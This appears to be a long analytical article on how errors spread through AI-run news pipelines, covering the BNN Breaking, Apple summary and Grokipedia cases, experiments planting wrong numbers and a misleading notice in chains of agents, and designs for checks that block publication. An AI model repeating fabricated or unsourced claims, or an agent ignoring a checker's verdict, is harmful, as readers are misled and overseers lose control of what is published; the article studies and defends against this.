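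BNN answered the lawsuit with an article accusing Fanning of "desperate tactics". It stopped publishing in April 2024, shortly after Google changed its search engine to show less unoriginal content and BNN's stories disappeared from the results. Microsoft ended the licence. Within about a week, the same operation had reappeared as TrimFeed, which closed in June when a reporter told Chahal that The New York Times was about to publish its investigation. A pipeline that had blocked BNN's site would still have accepted stories from TrimFeed.

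### Apple: false headlines under the BBC's name

In the autumn of 2024, Apple introduced software that condenses several notifications from one iPhone app, including news alerts, into a single line. TechSpot reports that on December 13, 48 hours after the feature became available in Britain, it produced a false headline from a set of BBC alerts. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reproduces the summary, which began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of the US insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody.

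People at the BBC wrote the alerts, the BBC's app delivered them, and Apple's software rewrote them on the phone. As far as anyone has reported, no other automated system then picked up the false version. The case still belongs here because readers saw a statement under the BBC's logo that nobody at the BBC had written.

Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that Apple's summaries came from a model with three billion parameters running on the phone. Such a model is tiny compared with those that write articles for AI-run news sites. In the Columbia Journalism Review test of short summaries, nearly all the models avoided fabrications, so Apple's errors may be due more to the model's size than to a general problem with AI summaries.

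Apple's AI news summaries turned a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into a false report that he had been arrested. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other summaries, shown under the BBC's logo, falsely stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

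The BBC complained in December, but Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised to label the summaries as written by AI, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Publishers and press groups objected that this was not enough. Readers would know from the label that a headline might be false, but they would still have to open the alerts to find out.

On January 16, 2025, 34 days after the Mangione summary, Apple announced that it was suspending the feature for news and entertainment apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* notes that developers got the change first, in a test version of the software, and that other users had to wait for a later update. The feature therefore kept running on many phones after the announcement.

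Willison concluded that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. That rule would amount to a ban on this product, because each phone wrote its own summaries from the alerts it had received and no editor could have read them in time. The BBC could not review them either, and learned of the errors from what people saw on their screens.

An automated check would have been possible because the correct alerts were on the same phone, but it would have had to compare meanings. A search for matching words would have approved the false summary, because "Netanyahu" and "arrest" both appear in a headline about an arrest warrant for Netanyahu. The darts error would have been easier to catch, since a fixture list would have shown that the final had not yet been played.

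Apple's earliest opportunity to catch the errors was before the launch, when it could have run the feature on several thousand old news alerts and paid people to compare the summaries with the originals. The feature produced a serious error within two days of reaching a new country, so it would probably have produced some in such a test. Apple could then have left news apps out from the start instead of removing them later.

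### Grokipedia: an AI-written source for other AI systems

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its Grok model writes and checks, in October 2025. It had 885,279 articles at launch, according to PPC Land. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work, so the people who run Grokipedia cannot have checked more than a small part of it themselves.

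Early in 2026, The Guardian tested whether ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model, used Grokipedia as a source. ChatGPT cited it nine times in response to more than a dozen questions, according to Tech Digest, a Nigerian technology site. The citations appeared in answers about fairly obscure topics, but not when the reporters asked about well-documented ones, such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

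The Guardian found that, in one answer, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for a false claim about the British historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. ChatGPT either didn't find the refutation or found it and gave it too little weight.

It is not known how the false claim entered Grokipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* mentions earlier findings of inaccuracies and slanted interpretations in the encyclopedia, but also makes the fair point that citing it among other sources isn't wrong in principle. OpenAI similarly told the newspaper that it aims to draw on a broad range of public sources. This policy is reasonable as long as the system can tell good sources from bad and the sources have different origins. An AI-written encyclopedia and the pages it draws on may share an origin.

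Assistants other than ChatGPT have also cited Grokipedia. The Guardian found references to it in some answers from Anthropic's Claude, and The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reported citations by Google's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's products. Storyboard18 reports that the marketing software company Ahrefs found Grokipedia citations in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from Google's AI Overviews and two from Perplexity. We can't tell from these counts which assistant relied on Grokipedia most without knowing how many answers Ahrefs collected from each. A citation also doesn't mean that the assistant repeated an error, since the cited article may be accurate.

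Another marketing firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, though its share had been rising since mid-November. That average may understate the risk for a news pipeline. If assistants cite Grokipedia mainly when few other pages exist on a subject, the risk is greatest for subjects that a local news site covers every day, such as a minor official's career or the history of a disputed building.

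This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of harm. The reports trace only one falsehood, which journalists found while looking for such errors, and nobody has shown that a reader acted on it. But they establish that a false claim can pass from one company's AI model to another's, and that publishing a correction elsewhere on the web isn't enough to stop it. It is unclear whether anyone has since corrected the claim in either place.

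The error could first have been caught at Grokipedia, if a person or program had compared the entry with a reliable account of Evans's career. ChatGPT could then have refused to repeat the claim, because it was about a living person and its only support was an AI-written page. The reporters were able to trace the claim to Grokipedia only because ChatGPT cited its source.

### Who noticed, and what they noticed

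In the table, "34 hours" runs from the moment when Google News indexed the story to Bloomberg's report of the denial.

| Case | Kind of error where it began | Kind of error for the systems that repeated it | Who raised the alarm | Time until someone stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | Outdated information | Error already in the source | The airline | 34 hours |
| BNN Breaking | Fabrication, since the photograph supplied an identity that the source withheld | Error already in the source | Fanning's solicitor | About a day |
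| Apple | Misreading | None known | The BBC | 34 days, and longer for many users |
| Grokipedia | Unknown | Error already in the source | Reporters at The Guardian | Unclear |

An error can become harder to detect once another system repeats it. BNN added Fanning's photograph to its story without support from the original article, so comparing the two would have exposed the mistake. MSN received the finished story with the photograph attached, and comparing its copy with BNN's would not have revealed the problem. This is a strong reason to check early, while the evidence that contradicts a mistake is still at hand.

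In three of the cases, some of that evidence was available to the automated systems. The United article contained a 97-cent share price, BNN's text included a statement that the defendant was anonymous, and the original BBC alerts were on the same phone as Apple's summary. None of the systems is known to have compared this evidence with the false report. For the Evans claim, Grokipedia's text might have looked entirely consistent, and a checker would have needed evidence from elsewhere.

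None of the four appears to have been planted, but someone could use the same routes to plant a false report. If Tribune was right that one visit put the United story on its list, anyone could have put it there on purpose.

In every case, someone outside the system raised the alarm. Nasdaq's trading halt limited the losses in United's shares, but the airline established that the story was false. In three cases, the person or organisation hurt by the error complained, and each had the means to be heard: a large company with a press office, a well-known broadcaster with a solicitor, and the BBC. Someone without such means might have waited much longer for a correction. Many errors, such as the wrong year for a bridge's opening, don't hurt anyone in particular, so there may be nobody with a reason to report them.

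Press Gazette's list of AI failures in 2026 follows a similar pattern. Tobitt reports that a reader alerted the New York Times to a book review containing language similar to The Guardian's, and that a reporter in Cleveland found her byline on a story published during her honeymoon. At the Dutch newspaper NRC, a journalist couldn't verify quotations in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, the paper's former editor-in-chief. Vandermeersch had himself noticed AI-made quotations in two of the posts in late 2025 but had not corrected them.

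In April 2026, the site Space Daily published an article that opened with a sentence left over from the AI that wrote it: "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The news site Futurism described the error in an investigation that Press Gazette listed in September. The error was plain enough for any reader to report, and somebody may have spotted it sooner, but a program that searched drafts for such phrases would have caught it before publication.

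These cases are a biased sample because they include only errors that someone noticed. They over-represent errors that moved a share price, named a celebrity, embarrassed a large publisher or left an obvious trace, and they can't be used to estimate how many errors went unnoticed. The times in the table are also biased, because three of the four cases date from 2023 or later, and an error from those years that takes ten years to come to light would not have appeared yet.

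The sample is also biased against automated checks. When a checker stops a false claim before publication, usually nobody reports it, so the public record consists almost entirely of errors that got past the checks. In the invented pipeline, the checker with a 20 percent miss rate stops 24 wrong claims a day and lets 6 through, or 2,190 in a year. If one in a hundred of those led to a public complaint, the outlet would have about 22 known errors. An outsider who studied those 22 would find that the checker had missed every one and that people had caught them all, although the checker had stopped 8,760 others that year. Measuring how well a check works requires knowing how many errors went in, which is why researchers plant errors in experiments on chains of agents.

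## Where in the chain to check

The best place to check depends on what happens to errors as they move along a chain of agents. Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, wrong numbers became harder to find as agents reworked them. In the other, later agents removed earlier agents' errors.

### Four agents and 346 wrong numbers

For the first experiment in *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial analysis. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Only the Researcher sees the filings, while each of the other three works from the previous agent's text.

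The chain answered 140 questions about company filings from FinanceBench, a question set with known answers. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers in each set of notes, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The filings stayed correct, so these errors resemble misreadings of the source rather than mistakes in it.

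Singh and Pawar follow one number down the chain. Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's notes give $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3 percent in a year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, with no filing to consult, approves the text as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". (The number is only 12.8 percent too high, less than the experiment's minimum, so this is probably an illustration and not one of the 346.)

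The example's figures imply that the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean costs fell by 4 percent. The Writer has explained a rise that never happened. Correcting only the $71.2 billion figure would leave that false explanation in place.

Two checkers then looked for the planted numbers after each agent finished. One was an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o, which had no source documents and could only assess whether a claim seemed plausible. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the true values.

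| Text checked | Found by the AI judge | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned figures into calculations, and fell again when the Writer turned calculations into prose. The Reviewer's step had little effect on detection because the Reviewer made few changes.

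Neither checker found 82 of the 346 numbers in the final text, but some of them may no longer have been there. In a later run without any checks, 39 percent of the planted numbers dropped out before the final report, as details often do when a model condenses a text. A number that has dropped out can mislead readers only if a conclusion drawn from it remains.

A better AI judge helped, at least at the start of the chain. Singh and Pawar tried five models on the Researcher's notes, and the best, Qwen3.5, found 87.0 percent of the planted numbers. The four models with results broken down by type of number were all better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high may look odd, but $71.2 billion is about as believable as $63.1 billion to a judge that can't open the filing.

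### Gates at every handoff

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain, this time with Google's gemini-2.5-flash as all four agents. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the Reviewer, and the third had a gate at each of the three handoffs. At each gate, a program compared the numbers with the true values and attached corrections for the next agent.

Without checks, 60.7 percent of the wrong numbers remained in the final report, compared with 58.4 percent with the check at the end and 16.2 percent with the gates. The gates also raised the number of reports free of planted errors from 26 to 96 out of 140.

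This is weaker evidence for checking early than it looks, because the check at the end could flag a wrong number but could not correct or block the text. The small difference between 60.7 and 58.4 percent must therefore be chance variation between runs. Singh and Pawar say that only the placement of the checks differed, but the power to act on their results differed too.

A check at the end of the chain could block a report, just as a publisher can hold a story. In the first experiment, the number-matching program still found 67.1 percent of the planted numbers in the final text, so such a check would probably have stopped many of them.

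The gates also had access to the true values, an advantage no newsroom has. Only 1 of their 266 interventions rejected a correct number. A real gate would have to rely on the documents the pipeline retrieved, including any errors in them.

Even with the right answers, the gates often left the text incomplete. In 87 of the 266 cases, they removed the wrong number without adding the correct one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for a lower quality score, 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44 with the check at the end. But the check at the end can't change the text, so that version should have scored about the same as the one without checks, which scored 4.16. Scores apparently vary by almost 0.3 between runs by chance, so the gates may have lowered quality less than the comparison suggests.

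### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive a gated chain. If *s* is a gate's miss rate, which they call its escape rate, then:

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

About 10.6 percent of errors should get past all three gates. Multiplying the rates assumes that the gates fail independently, so an error missed by one gate is no harder for the next gate to catch than any other error. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026), which describes a system for publishing scientific data, makes the same assumption. If each of *k* layers catches an error with probability *q*, an error gets past all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*.

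The experiment contradicts the assumption that the gates are independent. Three independent gates would together have caught about 89 percent of the planted numbers, but these caught 76.9 percent. The first gate missed 85 numbers, and the other two caught 5 of those, when independent gates should have caught about 48.

This is probably because all three gates ran the same program. If it couldn't match a number at the first handoff, for example because one text had "71200" and the other "$71.2B", it usually failed at the next handoff too. Different AI checkers can also share weaknesses, though perhaps fewer. For the invented pipeline with 30 wrong claims a day, the formula predicts that about 3 would get past the gates, but at the measured rate about 7 would.

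The formula predicts that 10.6 percent of wrong numbers will escape detection. Singh and Pawar compare this with the 16.2 percent that remained in the final reports, and attribute the gap to rounding and changes of format. But many numbers drop out of the text even without a gate, so some wrong numbers that escaped detection are missing from the final reports. The share that escaped detection was 23.1 percent, more than twice the prediction.

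Singh and Pawar calculated the third gate's escape rate of 89.3 percent from all 346 planted numbers, although most of those were no longer present at that gate. Their interpretation of the rate, that errors are almost impossible to find once they are part of a narrative, therefore needs a closer look. The counts below are converted from their percentages.

| After which agent | Wrong numbers left, no gates | Wrong numbers left, with gates | Flagged by the next gate | Share of those left |
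|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| Analyst | 319 | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Writer | 228 | 85 | 37 | 44% |
| Reviewer | 210 | 56 | no gate | |

(The counts start at 335 because the evaluation couldn't recognise 11 of the planted numbers in the text. The last column assumes that each flagged number was still there.)

The third gate flagged 37 of the 85 remaining wrong numbers, so its escape rate was about 56 percent, not 89. Much of the apparent difficulty came from having fewer errors to find. Prose may still have made the rest harder to find, or perhaps the 85 included most of the numbers that the program could never match. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

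The table also gives reason to doubt the advice that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined. That gate found most of the errors, but at least 158 of the 261 numbers it flagged were still in the Analyst's text. The first gate had already flagged nearly every number that the later gates flagged, and the repeated warnings may have finally got those numbers removed. Testing this would require a run with only the first gate, which Singh and Pawar don't report.

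### What the later agents can see

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors became less common along a chain. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. In these runs, they measured errors that the models made themselves rather than planted ones.

The fabrication score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. It combines an AI model's judgement with a measure of how closely each claim in an answer resembles a list of verified facts. A score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27.2 percent of the claims are false.

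In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes to individual claims help explain both drops. From one agent to the next, 35.2 percent of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4 percent became less wrong, and 7.3 percent got worse. Agents also deleted 11.4 percent, and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8 percent that had been right. Deletions can reduce the number of fabrications in an article simply by leaving less information in it.

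Part of the improvement may come from ending with a model that scores well, because the main runs seem to have used the models in the same order every time. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first agents, and Llama 3's is identical to the average for third agents. In separate runs with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, which is worse than the chains that ended with Llama but better than the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first. Revision probably helped, but by less than the full improvement in the main runs.

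The two experiments differ most in what each agent could use to correct a mistake. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, and the models already knew a lot about photosynthesis from their training. In Singh and Pawar's chain, each agent saw only the previous text and was unlikely to know Boeing's costs from memory. If the previous text contained a plausible wrong number, the agent had nothing to compare it with.

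News is more like the second case. No model learned in training how the Tucson council voted last Tuesday, so a later agent can correct the result only if it can see the minutes or a report. Neither experiment gave the later agents source documents, but Jamshidi and colleagues tested a single model that could retrieve some. Its accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.792 for a single model without documents and 0.769 for the three-agent chain.

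Both experiments used models weaker than the best of late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the gate experiment with stronger ones. The nearest test is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), in which 19 models edited documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. The errors were infrequent but severe, and nothing in the documents drew attention to them. A news story passes through far fewer steps, so the 25 percent figure doesn't apply to it, but the stronger models still introduced serious errors.

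### How the arrangement of agents matters

Some pipelines branch, such as Redazione Zero, which has two agents that gather news separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and programming, and every arrangement had the same computing budget.

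| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | Agents work separately and the system joins their results unchecked | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, with some direct exchange | 5.1 | 54.8% |
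| Centralised | A coordinator checks and combines their work | 4.4 | 53.7% |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work the independent agents' failures to coordinate caused. It doesn't mean they made 17 times as many mistakes in their final answers. They failed 63.0 percent of the tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success in the paper's statistical model.

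Agents that checked one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while agents that worked independently made 4.6 percent more. A publisher who adds a second research agent should therefore also add a step that compares the two sets of findings, because merely combining them may produce more errors than using one agent.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six popular systems for running groups of agents. In five of them, every agent came to rely on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the others. An error that started with the agent at the centre of a system reached all the others, while one that started with an agent at the edge reached only 10 to 16 percent.

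These figures probably overstate how fast an ordinary factual error spreads, because the notice was part of an agent's instructions and models are trained to follow instructions. The difference between centre and edge is still a good reason to check the work of an agent that supplies many others. In a newsroom, this might be the agent that keeps the shared notes on a running story. One wrong name in those notes could appear in every article about the story.

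### Errors that begin late

Singh and Pawar planted all their errors after the first agent, so their test was bound to favor an early gate. Real agents make mistakes throughout the chain. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such mistakes in three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It compared each agent's output with that agent's input to distinguish new errors from inherited ones.

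In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Most of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, such as a missing reference, but about 31 percent were statements that its material didn't support. These unsupported statements made up roughly a quarter of all the errors in the reports, and a check before the orchestrator could not have caught any of them.

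The sample was small, with 20 questions for each system, and the automatic labels agreed with people's judgements in 76 percent of cases. Even so, agents that summarised a single document clearly did better. They made mistakes in at most 15 percent of the sentences sampled, and sometimes in less than 1 percent, while AI-Q's search agent, which summarised all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62 percent. A pipeline that keeps its notes on each source separate should therefore make fewer errors, and a checker would have to compare each note with only one document.

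Removing unnecessary rewriting also helps. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that a text's meaning drifts further from the original each time a model reproduces it, and that stricter instructions reduce the drift. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator raw passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use uncited information. With these two changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose 5 percent, and the reports did not get worse.

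### Passing sources along with the text

A check late in the pipeline can compare a claim with its source only if the pipeline has kept a record of the source. Ordinary prose is a poor way to pass this information between agents. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 errors at handoffs and found that 29.1 percent were missing information, 27.3 percent were unclear references, and 36.8 percent were corrupted intermediate results.

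A more reliable handoff would give each claim its own record. For the Tucson vote, the record could contain the claim that the council rejected the contract 6–1, a link to the minutes, the exact sentence from them, and the date. A program could reject any record without a source. If the article later calls the vote "overwhelming", a checker can open the record and see whether 6–1 justifies the word.

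The record should also state how good the evidence is. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested this in *LaunderBench* with invented claims, such as the founding date of a fictional town. Several web pages gave the same date, but all depended on one anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. GPT-4o recognised the weak evidence in 97 of 100 such cases when asked directly. When only its written summary went to the next step, the warning was often lost, and 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established fact. Attaching GPT-4o's own label for the evidence to the summary cut this to 3.

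Links alone did not stop the worst-performing model from presenting the weak claim as fact. It did so in 22 of 30 cases when it received a full map of which page cited which, but never when it received a plain verdict on the evidence. Four OpenAI models that received correct verdicts in a fixed format accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones.

These results depend on the verdict being right. Agents could pass a wrong label down the chain just as reliably, so the record should keep the original passage for a later gate to check. Labels matter less with stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not present any of the 100 weak claims as fact, even without labels. Publishers that use cheaper models have more to gain from labels.

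A pipeline can also keep a shared register of claims. Xie and colleagues built one that marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverified whenever an agent sends a message. The system returns contradicted claims to the agent that wrote them, and either checks unverified claims further or passes them on with a warning. In their tests, the register kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. As with the labels, a false claim that enters the register as confirmed would mislead every agent that relies on it.

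### Placing the gates

Checking every step with an AI model can take a lot of computing time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff, since time spent on a checker can't be spent on writing. A checker is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than the writing agent would have avoided with that extra time. *Sherlock* (2025) proposes deliberately introducing errors to find the steps where they do the most damage, and putting checkers at those steps.

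Exact checks largely avoid this problem. Singh and Pawar's three number-matching gates made no calls to a language model and added about 0.9 seconds in total. A news pipeline can run such checks at every handoff and save the slower comparisons of meaning for the handoffs where they are most useful.

One place to check is between research and drafting, before the writing agent rephrases the facts. Suppose the Tucson vote was 6–1 and the research agent copies it as 5–2. Comparing the notes with the minutes will reveal the mistake, but adding up the votes won't, because the total is still seven. If the error gets through, the writing agent may drop the numbers and describe "a divided council". A checker would then have to decide whether a 6–1 vote counts as divided, which is much harder than seeing that 5–2 doesn't match 6–1.

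Another place to check is after the last change to the article, because the writing agent can introduce new errors. This check has to come after the headline, the picture and any automatic edits are final. BNN's false report about Dave Fanning came from a photograph, and Rosenbaum believes that an AI altered quotations while editing a manuscript.

This final check must be able to block publication. *VReAct* (2026) describes a design where the program running the agents enforces a checker's verdict, so the writing agent can't ignore it. The agent gets a limited number of attempts to fix the problem. If they all fail, the system produces no answer and reports which check blocked it. A publisher using this design would hold the story at that point rather than publish the least flawed version.

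The rule works only if permissions enforce it. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* describes a data-publishing system in which the agents that check files can't change them, and the agents that coordinate the work can't publish. A newsroom could similarly keep the website's password from the agent that writes the articles. The publishing program would accept only the version that passed the final check, and any later edit, even to a headline, would require the article to pass that check again.

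## Checking the sources before anything is written

An article that repeats a false source will pass any check that only compares the article with that source. A pipeline therefore has to decide which documents to accept as evidence before the writing agent sees them. It needs to check where a document's information first appeared, how old it is and whether the people behind it exist. It should also look for a document closer to the event and count how many separate origins support each claim.

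### Following a claim back to its origin

The page a search returns is often a copy. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that chatbots often cited syndicated versions of articles instead of the originals, according to *Chatbots churn news but how accurate are they*. To find the origin, a research agent must follow links and credits back to a page that credits nobody else. That page may be a first-hand record, such as a council's minutes. If the page doesn't indicate how its author got the information, the pipeline should record the origin as unknown.

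The agent has to open every source along the way, because a claim can be credited to a source that never made it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. Meta AI credited one of these, about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, to the French magazine Le Point, which never ran it. The claim had appeared in a video impersonating Le Point, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had amplified it. A search of the magazine's site would have found no such article. That is a good reason to reject the claim, although a paywall or an incomplete archive can also hide a real article.

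The pipeline should next check the date. A page may show the date of an event, the article's publication date or the date of its last edit. The pipeline should store these separately and leave a missing one blank, rather than fill it in as Google News did in the United Airlines case.

Language models can also add a date that isn't in the source. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, Russia had not. Mistral Large answered that Russia controlled the village "as of August 2026". Claude Sonnet 5 dated the Russian reports to July 19, so Mistral had probably presented an announcement several weeks old as current.

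Claude also noted that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. The ministry's statement is a first-hand source for what the ministry announced, but it doesn't prove who holds the village. The pipeline's record and the article should therefore both read "the ministry said that Russia had taken Volnoye". Claims in a company's press release about its own product should be attributed to the company in the same way.

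First-hand documents are harder for software to read than news stories about them, because minutes and court filings are often PDFs or scans. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that automatic text extraction failed for 27 percent of 26,266 web sources. PDFs made up about a seventh of the failures. A pipeline that skips documents it can't read will end up relying on secondhand accounts of them.

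### How eight pages become two origins

Suppose that a research agent finds eight pages that all say Tucson's rejected camera contract would have cost $1.2 million a year. (The figure and the pages are invented.)

| Page | Where its figure comes from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| City staff memo | The staff's own estimate | City |
| Television report | Links to the memo | City |
| Newspaper story | Quotes the memo | City |
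| News aggregator | Rewrites the television report | City |
| AI-written local site | Credits the newspaper, without a link | City |
| Vendor's press release | The vendor's own price | Vendor |
| Trade magazine | Reprints the press release | Vendor |
| Traffic-safety blog | Credits nobody, but repeats an odd phrase from the press release | Vendor |

A program can follow the links by itself, but for the blog it has to compare wording. Two pages with the same unusual phrase or typo probably share an origin. A typo is the better clue because two writers are unlikely to make the same one separately.

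If each of the two origins had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the other, both would be wrong 1 percent of the time. An agent that treated all eight pages as independent would put the chance that they are all wrong at 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. Even 1 percent is too low if the city's staff copied the vendor's price into their memo, because then there is only one origin and the chance of error is 10 percent. The documents may not show whether they did, in which case someone has to ask the city.

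Tracing pages to their origins takes time. If every claim had eight pages and each page took three steps to trace, the invented pipeline's 1,000 claims would need 24,000 retrievals a day. Stopping once two origins are found would save most of that work. A bigger problem is that requiring two origins would keep the pipeline from publishing some true stories, because much local news has only one. A sensible exception would be to accept a single official record for the things it exists to record, such as the count in a council vote, and require a second origin for anything else.

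### Claims confirmed by their own copies

In *circular reporting*, sources seem to confirm a claim but got it, directly or indirectly, from the place it first appeared. Eric Randall described a Wikipedia case in The New Yorker in 2014. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it "a Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up as a joke. It spread to hundreds of websites, then to The Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago. By 2014, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 story in The Telegraph as support for the nickname.

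Someone who checked that citation would have found a real article in a national newspaper containing the right words. But the article was published two years after the claim first appeared, so it could not have been its source. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so a program can find the edit that introduced a statement and check whether it cited a source. Most websites keep no such public history, so an agent can only look for the earliest available copy.

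AI systems can create circular sourcing faster, as when ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, which another AI model wrote. A news pipeline can even end up citing itself. After a few weeks at 50 articles a day, its search results will include its own stories and other sites' rewrites of them. It can easily exclude its own website, but to catch the rewrites it has to trace each story's origin. If a story came from one of its own articles, the pipeline should go back to the evidence it stored for that article and not count the rewrite as new evidence.

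### Sources that AI wrote

WIRED was almost certainly describing the paper *Synthetic Sources?* when it reported that AI tools surfaced AI-written sources 16 percent of the time, though the details differ a little. WIRED mentioned Claude and four topics, but Allaham and Diakopoulos tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment.

Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed 3,056 of 19,154 cited pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT, so the choice of search tool matters a good deal.

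The 16 percent is probably too low. In trials, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 33 of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23 percent. (This is rough, because people may have written some of the 105.)

None of this measures accuracy. The pages Pangram flagged include some on a US government site that hosts medical research papers, and a researcher who used AI to polish a paper may have reported the results accurately. An agent can use an AI-written page as a lead and open the sources it names, but shouldn't count the page as confirmation.

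Blocking the worst websites would not help much, because the 25 most-cited sites accounted for only 2.9 percent of the AI-written pages, and two-thirds of the sites with any such pages had just one. The pipeline cannot rely on disclosure either, since Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a notice of AI use and found none. It therefore has to test each page with a detector, which will miss some AI-written pages, or trace the origin of every page, whoever wrote it. Tracing takes more work but also works on pages that people copied from other sources.

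### Authors and experts who do not exist

In August 2025, WIRED and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who appears to have been invented. OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* says that at least six outlets had published the articles, which were apparently AI-generated. The OECD's summary is itself labelled as AI-generated. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes a pitch about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people secretly train to investigate deaths. The editor who received it, Jacob Furedi, looked into the place and found that the story didn't make sense. A program could check whether such a town exists by looking for it in an official list of place names.

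A payment problem exposed Blanchard at WIRED. Tobitt describes the same thing at the Mississippi Free Press, which published a column in April 2026 and grew suspicious when the author's invoice arrived under another name. The editor then found that the social media links in the author's emails were dead and that the portrait was AI-generated. A pipeline that builds stories from published pages doesn't pay writers, so it would have had no invoice to check, only an article in WIRED, which any list of trustworthy sources would include.

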